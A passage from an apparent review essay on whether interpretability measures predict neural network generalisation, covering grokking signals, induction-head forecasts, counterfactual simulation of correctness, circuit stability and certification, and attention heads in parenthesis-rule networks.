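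The task was addition modulo 97, with 40% of the pairs used for training and five runs per setting. At first, redundancy was high and synergy was low. Synergy then rose rapidly as redundancy fell, while the test loss was at a peak. With weak weight decay, both scores later dropped and rose again before the network generalised. With stronger weight decay, the network generalised straight after the first rise in synergy. In both cases, synergy peaked first, and test accuracy improved as synergy fell.

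Clauw and colleagues also report that an early peak in synergy might predict whether a network will grok. Networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had the peak and grokked, while those with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. Weight decay of 10 or 50 may stop a network from learning much, in which case low training accuracy would also predict that it won't grok.

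Another problem is that Clauw and colleagues estimated entropies with a Gaussian copula, which reshapes each variable into a bell curve and then uses only the correlations between pairs. In the XOR example every such correlation is zero, so the estimated synergy would be zero too. The method can detect simpler joint effects, such as one variable being the sum of two others.

One experiment tested whether synergy matters causally by training only the most synergistic clusters of units, with all other units fixed at zero. With strong weight decay, these smaller networks grokked sooner than the full one. However, the remaining units did not do much worse when trained without the synergistic ones.

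### What each method needs to know

Computing restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the complete solution. Nobody could have computed them at epoch 5,000 of the first run, because the five frequencies were known only from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures are typically built from the finished network and then applied to earlier snapshots. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures are specific to one task, and that they can't predict in advance when grokking will happen.

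A researcher can compute synergy during training without any knowledge of the task, but the number of combinations to search doubles with every added cluster, from about a thousand for 10 clusters to over a million for 20. Synergy is also harder to interpret than excluded loss, which rises for a known reason. A rise in synergy could precede either generalisation or the dip that Clauw and colleagues saw under weak weight decay, and they told the two apart by looking at the rest of the run. So far, both methods describe grokking afterwards, and only synergy could be tried as a forecast on a new task without first solving it.

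### A lead over grokking proves little

A signal that comes before grokking may be unrelated to it. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 transformers, of which 179 grokked. All 179 memorised their training set first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by longer than the internal signal under study did. Anything that changes while a network is memorising will therefore appear to predict grokking.

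The signal was synchronisation, meaning that many hidden units respond to the same frequency. Its timing had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the timing of grokking. For multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation across runs was 549 steps for the grokking step and 1,110 steps for the delay between synchronisation and grokking. Adding the average delay to the synchronisation step would therefore predict grokking less accurately than always guessing the average grokking step.

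Synchronisation usually preceded grokking only when the analysis used knowledge of the task. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a version of this works for remainders. When Sivasankar listed the possible answers in order of these logarithms, synchronisation came first in 17 of the 20 networks for the prime 97. It came first in only one when the answers were in numerical order, with the same activations and measure. An earlier version of the paper called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking, but Sivasankar has withdrawn that claim.

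### Changes that come late

Some internal changes follow generalisation. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the weights that represent the input numbers, which is roughly how many independent directions they use. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, the rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy rose. Under two slightly different limits on weight size, it was about 46 and 48 at grokking. With more training, the first stayed near 42 and the second fell to about 12. This kind of compression happens too late to predict generalisation or explain why it began.

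The evidence is less clear on whether the total size of the weights changes before generalisation. *ILDR* (2026) describes it as usually shifting at or after the transition. In Nanda and colleagues' network, it was already falling during circuit formation, but it fell faster during cleanup.

A network may also reach high accuracy by one method and adopt another later. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares two transformers on sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. The larger one, with 86 million weights, reached 95% accuracy using simple statistics, and the sign of a symbolic mechanism appeared only after about 6.5 times as many training steps as that took. In the smaller one, with half a million weights, accuracy and the mechanism appeared together. The order can therefore depend on model size, even for the same task.

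### Looking for grokking in language models

It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Language models usually train on most of their text only once, so they don't spend a long period repeating examples they have already memorised.

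Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report a local version of grokking in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a few of its many experts. Benchmark scores rose well after the loss on related training text had levelled off. Meanwhile, different inputs began to take more similar routes through the experts. Across four subject areas, the difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss was an unreliable guide to accuracy.

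These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They come from one model and include only those of its ten snapshots taken after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Any two quantities that change steadily over a few snapshots will correlate strongly, whether or not they are related. Snapshots from after the rise began also can't show that routing changes before it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that the model received extra training before each benchmark test, which could have affected the results.

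Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million weights to predict text, then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For five grammatical rules, accuracy reached 80% sooner on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on other sentences. They left out a sixth rule, which showed no delay. After accuracy improved, the models' activations separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better. But this change accompanied the improvement, and they didn't test whether it could have predicted the improvement.

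### Scoring the warnings

A fair test of an early signal must include runs in which the network never generalises, to measure how often the signal raises a false alarm. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses 5 new runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, and finds that how early the warning comes depends on the alarm threshold. With only 12 runs that didn't grok, each false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points.

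Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used 466 grokking runs to test whether generalisation can be predicted. For networks classifying handwritten digits, a combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. This combination failed when Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer tracked progress. For arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms down to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more signs of progress than those that were about to. Another signal, which needed no labels, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to detect mostly Howe's changes to the training.

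Howe had more success with induction heads, the attention heads that let a language model continue a repeated sequence. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, they help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". They rely on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starts, and recorded when this previous-token head appeared. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models, and the forecast interval was right for 10 of 10 wider models and 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

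Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without copying. The rule now raised a false alarm in all 10 runs where the model could not learn to copy. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required the first behavioural signs of copying. The previous-token score is an input-response measure, taken from recorded attention. It worked as a forecast because earlier research had established what induction heads depend on, and it failed once the previous-token head had another use.

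Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, and its controlled experiments use very small models. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) provides some support from larger ones. It reports that a formula fitted to five models from the public Pythia family predicted when induction would emerge in six others, with a median error of 5%. In a separate check, predictions based on the earlier head had an average error of 8.7%, while those based on randomly chosen heads were no better than guessing. However, Howe found that five Pythia models with the same batch and context sizes all learned to copy after about the same amount of text, so predicting one from another may be fairly easy.

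Training settings alone may be enough to predict the timing in such cases. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the timing across 35 models using only the batch size and the length of text each model reads at once, without any internal measure. It finds that model size makes no significant difference. This method gives the same prediction for every model trained with the same settings, so it couldn't have distinguished between Howe's 30 transformers.

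## Can internal mechanisms predict which unfamiliar inputs a model gets right?

Knowing when a model will learn a skill doesn't tell us which inputs it will then handle correctly. One way to predict that is to work out the steps a model goes through when it answers familiar questions correctly, then check whether it goes through the same steps on an unfamiliar one. To do this, we first need a way to test whether a network with billions of weights really carries out a few simple steps.

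### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more complicated one. Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value, S, and then adds the third. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that started with the last two numbers would give the same answers.

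An interchange intervention can test it, by copying an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another:

1. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5. S should be 4, and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activation of the hidden unit that supposedly carries S. S should now be 9.
3. Run it on 1, 3 and 5 again, with that unit set to the recorded activation.

If the hypothesis is right, the output changes to 9 + 5 = 14. If the unit carries the sum of the last two numbers instead, the output is 1 + 11 = 12. If the unit plays no part in the calculation, the output stays at 9.

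Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a much lower IIA. Unlike setting a unit to zero, an interchange intervention uses a value the network produces on a real input, though combining that value with the other activations may still be unnatural.

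In a language model, one variable usually involves many units. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a subspace, a set of directions in a layer that together carry the variable. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which replaces the part of the activations inside the subspace and keeps the rest:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_source

The rows of Q are the directions, I is the identity matrix, and r_base and r_source are the activations from the two runs. Suppose a layer has two units and their sum carries the variable. The activations are (3, 1) in the base run and (6, 2) in the source run. The intervention replaces the base sum of 4 with the source sum of 8 but keeps the base difference of 2, which gives (5, 3). The search adjusts Q, but not the language model's weights, so that the outputs after these interventions match the simple model's predictions as closely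 as possible.

### Predicting whether one answer is right

Indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the earlier GPT-2 experiment, shows how this can predict mistakes. Given "Ann and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to", a language model should answer "Ann". The simple model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first or second name. Huang and colleagues found this variable in layers 9 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, at the second mention of the repeated name.

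The method they call counterfactual simulation then works like this:

1. Collect familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence, such as one that uses the names of Chinese poets, and record the activations in the position subspace.
3. Copy those activations into the model's runs on a sample of the familiar sentences.
4. Count how often the model now outputs the name in the position expected for the unfamiliar sentence.

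If the expected answer is "first", the model should output the first name in every familiar sentence. If it does so in 19 runs out of 20, the score is 0.95. A low score suggests the model didn't compute the position in the usual way, so its answer to the unfamiliar sentence is probably wrong. This assumes the model has no other method that works.

Researchers can take the expected position from the unfamiliar sentence or from the model's answer to it. If they take it from the sentence, they already know the right answer and could compare it directly with the model's. Results on such simple tasks are therefore best treated as a test of the principle. The method would be more useful where nobody knows the right answer.

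Their second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier on familiar sentences to read "first" or "second" from the position subspace. For an unfamiliar sentence, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. The score is low if the activations lie between those for "first" and "second", and may also be low if they lie far outside the familiar range. Value probing takes much less compute than counterfactual simulation, which needs a separate run for every familiar sentence in the sample.

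### Ten unfamiliar settings

Huang and colleagues used five tasks: indirect object identification, the price question described earlier, naming a city's country (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and following an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect how to solve it. The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

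They compared their methods with two older kinds of predictor. Confidence scores use the probability the model gives its own answer. Correctness probes are linear classifiers trained on activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

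Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten settings, and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Here are six of the settings where it won:

| Change | Best of four confidence scores | Probe at the end of the prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price question: different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
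| RAVEL: template in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL: example cities all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: extra distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On familiar inputs, the causal methods had no consistent advantage. On the price question, for example, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency sign changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and the simulation's to 0.86.

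Tests on RAVEL show the same difference. Each prompt contained two example cities from the same country, followed by a question about a city from another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score and the simulation both had an AUC-ROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, but the simulation's stayed at 0.93.

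These comparisons change both the features and the method of prediction, so they can't show that the causal features are responsible. A better comparison uses the same kind of probe on different features. Averaged over the six unfamiliar settings for the price, indirect object and RAVEL tasks, the probe scored 0.68 on features outside the causal subspace, 0.70 at the end of the prompt and 0.81 on the causal variables. In the other two tasks, the causal variable is at the end of the prompt, so the last two probes did equally well. This is good evidence that causal features are more robust predictors. Huang and colleagues also claim that only features the model uses can be reliable signals. That is too strong, because Li and colleagues predicted the parenthesis networks' behaviour from attention patterns that sometimes worked against that behaviour.

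### Where causal features did less well

Confidence scores were competitive on tasks that mainly test knowledge. On familiar MMLU questions, they reached 0.81, and counterfactual simulation reached 0.79. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and its questions share only the multiple-choice format. The simple model therefore describes how the language model picks an option, but not how it works out the answer.

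Value probing was also disappointing, averaging 0.75 over the ten settings, only slightly above the 0.72 of a basic confidence score. The results of counterfactual simulation also depend on the scoring rule. On the price question with a new currency sign, it scored 0.86 when Huang and colleagues extracted the model's yes or no from its output, but 0.62 when they used the probabilities of the first tokens. Extracting the answer requires rules for recognising it, which may not exist for open-ended text.

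A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee good predictions. Features with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, the model might always read the item's price correctly but sometimes make a mistake when comparing it with the limits. The price would then have a large effect on the answer but couldn't be used to detect the mistake. To be useful for prediction, a feature has to affect the answer and also differ between the model's successes and failures.

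The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes methods easier to compare but is unlike most real uses. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are mistakes. If only 4% of all answers are wrong, 14% of the flagged answers are mistakes.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from one model. In a test on familiar RAVEL questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 on a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 0.65 for the best confidence-based method. Huang and colleagues didn't try it on a model with 70 billion weights because it would have taken too much computing power.

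### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed making coarser predictions, about types of problem instead of individual inputs. Sun uses "circuit stability" to mean how consistent a model's circuits are across subtasks. For example, a model that has properly learned to add should use much the same circuit for three-digit numbers as for four-digit ones. If it uses a different circuit for each length, it will eventually be given a length for which it has no circuit.

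Instead of deciding which connections belong to a circuit, Sun gives every connection e a score:

c(e) = average of [loss with e ablated − normal loss]

The full list of scores is a soft circuit. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the connections by their scores on each and calculates the rank correlation. A model's stability is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks, with more weight given to common subtasks. If the task can be divided up in several ways, Sun uses the lowest average.

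The first case study looked at how Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. That gives 64 subtasks, one for each combination of lengths. When Sun linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, the subtasks formed roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, even though order doesn't matter in addition. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20%. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single group, so their circuits seem to share some important parts.

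Within each group, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. Sun fitted exponential curves to two of the groups, with R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). A high R² is easier to reach here because each curve has three adjustable parameters and at most eight points to fit.

The second study tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions such as "not (not True)". If "not" is the only operator, adding parentheses never changes the answer. But phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy was steadier and the model's answers were more consistent.

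Sun concludes that whether greater stability is better depends on the task. That is reasonable, but it limits stability's usefulness as a predictor. A difference between two circuits could be a sign of failure or of success, and we can't tell which unless we already know whether the model should treat the two kinds of input alike.

The third study tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had to judge whether statements about sport were plausible, such as a footballer scoring a touchdown. Chain-of-thought prompting improved both models' accuracy and significantly raised their circuit stability. However, Sun divided the questions into five groups at random, so the groups weren't different subtasks. Sun acknowledges that the result is in some sense a measure of how much circuits vary between samples. Longer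 answers might reduce that variation by giving more tokens to average over.

All three studies show circuit differences alongside differences in accuracy on the same kinds of problem. None tests whether stability measured on familiar problems predicts accuracy on new ones, which Huang and colleagues did test for their features.

### Circuits change with the data and the method

Circuit measurements are also noisy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 for individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. When they used edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Sun used a refined version of this approximation.

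Méloux and colleagues then resampled each data set 100 times and searched for the circuit again. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts or generating new ones gave an average overlap of about 0.8.

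Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. Two versions of the search found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and only 3 connections were in both, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly the better explanation. The lowest overlap in indirect object identification was 0.071, between circuits of 9 and 6 connections that shared one. That result is less worrying because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, and there is little reason to expect two bad explanations to be similar.

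Soft circuits avoid one source of instability, the cutoff for including a connection. But the scores are still noisy, and this noise could make two subtasks look different when the model treats them the same way. Comparing two random halves of the same subtask would show how much difference to expect from noise alone. Sun doesn't report this comparison for addition. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how much their circuits change under resampling, and tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

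### Certifying a circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a remedy that works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Make many smaller versions of the data set by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Find a circuit with each version.
3. Keep a component if its probability of being in the circuit is above a threshold τ, and rule it out if its probability of being absent is above τ.
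4. Leave out all the components in between, because the evidence about them is unstable.

They prove that the decisions to keep or rule out a component would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the original data set, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

In their main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Raising p to 0.9 would extend it to five changes, but the search would have only a tenth of the data each time. With larger data sets, they could guarantee stability under up to 59 changes. They used 1,000 smaller data sets, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

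The certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate than ordinary ones. In GPT-2, they reproduced the right answers on three familiar tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On a reworded version of the hardest task, the certified circuit was 91% accurate and the ordinary one 85%. In an image classifier, Anani and colleagues found a circuit for each class and tested it on pictures of that class. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, the ordinary ones 60% and the full network 7%.

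In that last comparison, each circuit was scored only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. We therefore can't conclude from the result that certified circuits classify difficult photographs better than the full network, or use it to predict which photographs the full network will get right.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the data set. Two search methods could produce certified circuits that disagree almost completely, as uncertified circuits did in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. A method that always returned the same wrong circuit would also pass certification. Certification is good for removing components that depend on a few examples, but it can't replace a test of whether the circuit predicts anything.

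### Flexible maps can fit any network

Causal abstraction has a different weakness, which lies in the alignment map it uses to match a network to a simple model. This map translates the network's activations into the simple model's variables. Huang and colleagues used a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm perfectly.

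One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations, as they did in the tanh networks of the information-plane experiments. Because the activations then identify the input, a flexible enough map can use them to compute any variable the algorithm needs, and the analysis attributes the map's computation to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. With flexible maps, they reached 100% IIA for indirect object identification in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with very small trained models that can't do the task. Perfect IIA is therefore no evidence of a mechanism unless the map is limited in some way. However, the maps needed for perfect IIA became simpler during training, so the complexity of the map may itself be informative, though there is no principled way to decide how much complexity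 to allow.

The proof doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, and the results of Huang and colleagues rely on that restriction. But some features in language models aren't linear, and a linear search may miss them. Huang and colleagues accept this, but say that linear methods can still partly succeed and that how well these methods generalise is an empirical question.

Their experiments also provide a check that IIA lacks. A map flexible enough to fit any network could score perfectly on IIA, but there is no obvious reason it would predict which unfamiliar questions a model gets wrong. They suggest that when two candidate features have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts correctness better.

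### The mechanism has to be known first

Counterfactual simulation can only check for a mechanism that somebody has already described and located. Huang and colleagues took all their simple models from earlier research. No such description exists for most of what language models do.

They reply that automated methods for describing a model's features are improving, and that researchers could test the descriptions with interchange interventions. They also reply that partial knowledge can be enough. On MMLU questions with a distracting extra option, knowing only how the model selects an option was enough to beat the best confidence score. The gain was small, though, and the result was far below the near-perfect one for indirect object identification, where the mechanism is well understood.

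Counterfactual simulation does have a practical advantage when mistakes are rare. It needs only familiar questions that the model answered correctly, whereas a correctness probe has to learn from wrong answers, which may be hard to collect.

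## Can internal structure predict which models will generalise?

Counterfactual simulation predicts a single model's individual answers, but choosing between trained models requires a score for each one. Two recent studies tested such scores on large collections of networks. One supports recorded attention patterns as predictors, while the other supports circuits found by intervention.

### Two rules for parentheses

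Li and colleagues trained networks that read strings of up to 40 parentheses and answered yes or no. Both rules can be stated simply using depth, the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts a string if its depth ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never drops below zero.

| String | Depth after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training? |
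|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| ((() | 1, 2, 3, 2 | no | no | yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | no | no | yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no | no |

Li and colleagues tested every network on 1,000 strings of the last kind, which they had kept out of training. A network that accepts them all is following the counting rule, and one that rejects them all is following the nesting rule.

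The 270 networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Each combination had 15 networks, with different starting weights and different orders of training data. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. On the new strings, 66 networks accepted everything and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. They didn't do this on familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors, so an ordinary held-out test didn't reveal it.

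### Heads that track violations

Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last parenthesis. Li and colleagues recorded how much attention each head directed from this marker to each parenthesis. They call a parenthesis a violation if the depth there is below zero. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to the violations from its attention to the other parentheses. A head is hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other parentheses.

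Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types:

- A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to the violations. In both "()))" and "())(", it picks out the parentheses where the depth is negative.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to the violations only if the last parenthesis is one of them. In "()))" it picks out the third and fourth parentheses, which are violations. In "())(" the depth ends at zero, so it picks out everything except the violation.

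Of the networks with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

The prediction was that a network with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. The prediction missed about a third of the networks that rejected more than half, because a network can apply the nesting rule without any head that meets the 80% criterion.

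Li and colleagues also compared the rule with two other predictors, which they fitted on some networks and tested on others. One used five general attention statistics, such as how much attention went to the last tenth of the string. The other used only the training settings. These are the AUC-ROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Networks chosen at random | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
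|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the test networks shared their settings with networks already seen, the settings alone were the best predictor, because depth and weight decay strongly influenced which rule a network learned. The random split also inflates the head rule's score, since a third of the networks had only one layer, and none of those had a hierarchical head or learned to nest. The right-hand column better shows what the attention patterns add. An AUC-ROC of 0.73 is useful, but a predictor with that score still makes many mistakes.

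### Flattening the attention

To test whether the patterns helped networks apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the preceding symbols, then retested the networks on the new strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer strings, as we would expect if those heads helped apply the rule. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Both types of head were correlated with use of the nesting rule, yet the sign-matching heads apparently hindered it. Altering one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

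However, Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on new strings for the ablation comparison, but by their behaviour on familiar strings for the prediction. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by familiar strings for the ablation, flattening the attention tended to lower the rejection rate for both types. So the patterns that worked as an advance prediction were generally not harmful. The harmful patterns also correlated with nesting, but identifying them required running the network on the unfamiliar strings.

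The ablations also show that causal tests on familiar data can miss large effects on new data. Flattening the attention in these heads greatly affected accuracy on new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24.

### Predicting a rule without carrying it out

A shared cause can explain how an attention pattern predicts a rule that it doesn't implement. Suppose an earlier layer computes the depth at each parenthesis. The attention pattern and the final answer may then both depend on that depth, just as units a and b both copied x in the confounding example. The pattern is evidence that the network computes depth, and a network that computes depth is more likely to use it.

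The sign-matching heads may even do harm, because on the new strings they direct attention away from the violations, the only evidence that the answer should be no. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that goes wrong on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers and the heads were more common in models trained with it.

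Whether a predictor of this kind works depends on which networks it is applied to. Li and colleagues could check that hierarchical heads are associated with nesting because they had 270 networks and knew how each one treated the new strings. If someone trained a network to produce hierarchical heads, those heads might no longer indicate how it treats new strings.

### Forming questions

They repeated the test with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that learned to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does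 dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) correctly gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings couldn't predict which rule a model would use. Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 models. We calculate from their reported precision and recall that 45 of those 59 models mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 models without such a head. That is a real difference, but a forecast based on whether a model had such a head would be wrong for 22 of the 79 models.

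Ablating these heads changed performance on the new sentences by less than a percentage point on average, and performance on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Here the pattern predicted the rule without noticeably helping or hindering it. The reversal in the parenthesis networks is therefore not evidence of what usually happens.

### How easy a cue is to extract

Researchers have also tried using information-based scores to predict which rule a model will adopt. In 2021, Charles Lovering and colleagues studied language models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They found that when two cues both fit the fine-tuning data, which one the model came to rely on depended partly on how easily each cue could be extracted from the model's activations before fine-tuning, and partly on how much evidence the data gave for each.

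They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL). A small classifier, called a probe, learns to read a cue from the activations. The score is the number of bits needed to send the cue's labels to someone who already has the activations, using the same block-by-block method as the regret score for network weights. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) expresses the result as a compression ratio:

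compression = bits needed without the activations / bits needed with them

Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels at one bit each takes 1,000 bits. If using the probe's predictions reduces this to 200 bits, the compression is 1,000/200 = 5. Unlike the probe's accuracy, this score also reflects how many examples the probe needs before it predicts well.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later tested reinforcement learning in place of ordinary fine-tuning. It compared a target cue, which the model is supposed to learn, with a spurious one. The probe scores the target cue by distinguishing examples with both cues from examples with only the spurious one, so the spurious cue can't help it. In one sentiment task, the spurious cue took 171 bits to extract and the target cue took 907. In another, the spurious cue took 897 bits and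 the target cue took 159. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning also favours the cue that is easier to extract.

Ease of extraction can help to forecast what a model will learn, but it is poor evidence of what a trained model relies on. The study of debiasing applied the MDL score to trained models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to use shortcuts, such as predicting that one follows when the sentences share many words. Training meant to stop them relying on these shortcuts made the shortcuts easier to extract from their activations, possibly because a model needs to represent a shortcut to correct for it.

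Both uses require someone to name the competing cues in advance. *Dissecting Representation Structure in Vision Transformers* (Nguyen and Cheung, 2026) proposes a more general score, the entropy of a model's features. The paper reports that this score reliably indicates how well vision transformers (transformers that process images) generalise, especially when it is calculated from the linear parts within each layer. The models tested vary in size, so size is an obvious alternative explanation to rule out.

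### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, start from a different idea. If a network recognises dogs in the same way in photographs and in cartoons, it will probably recognise them in other styles too. They test for this by comparing circuits:

1. Take a network already trained on ImageNet, freeze its weights and insert small trainable layers called adapters. Train these and a final classifier on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons.
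2. For each class in each domain, set the adapter units to zero one at a time. Record how much the score for the correct class falls.
3. Keep the units with the largest effects in each layer.
4. Ablate each of these units in turn, and connect it to any kept unit in the next layer whose activation changes enough.

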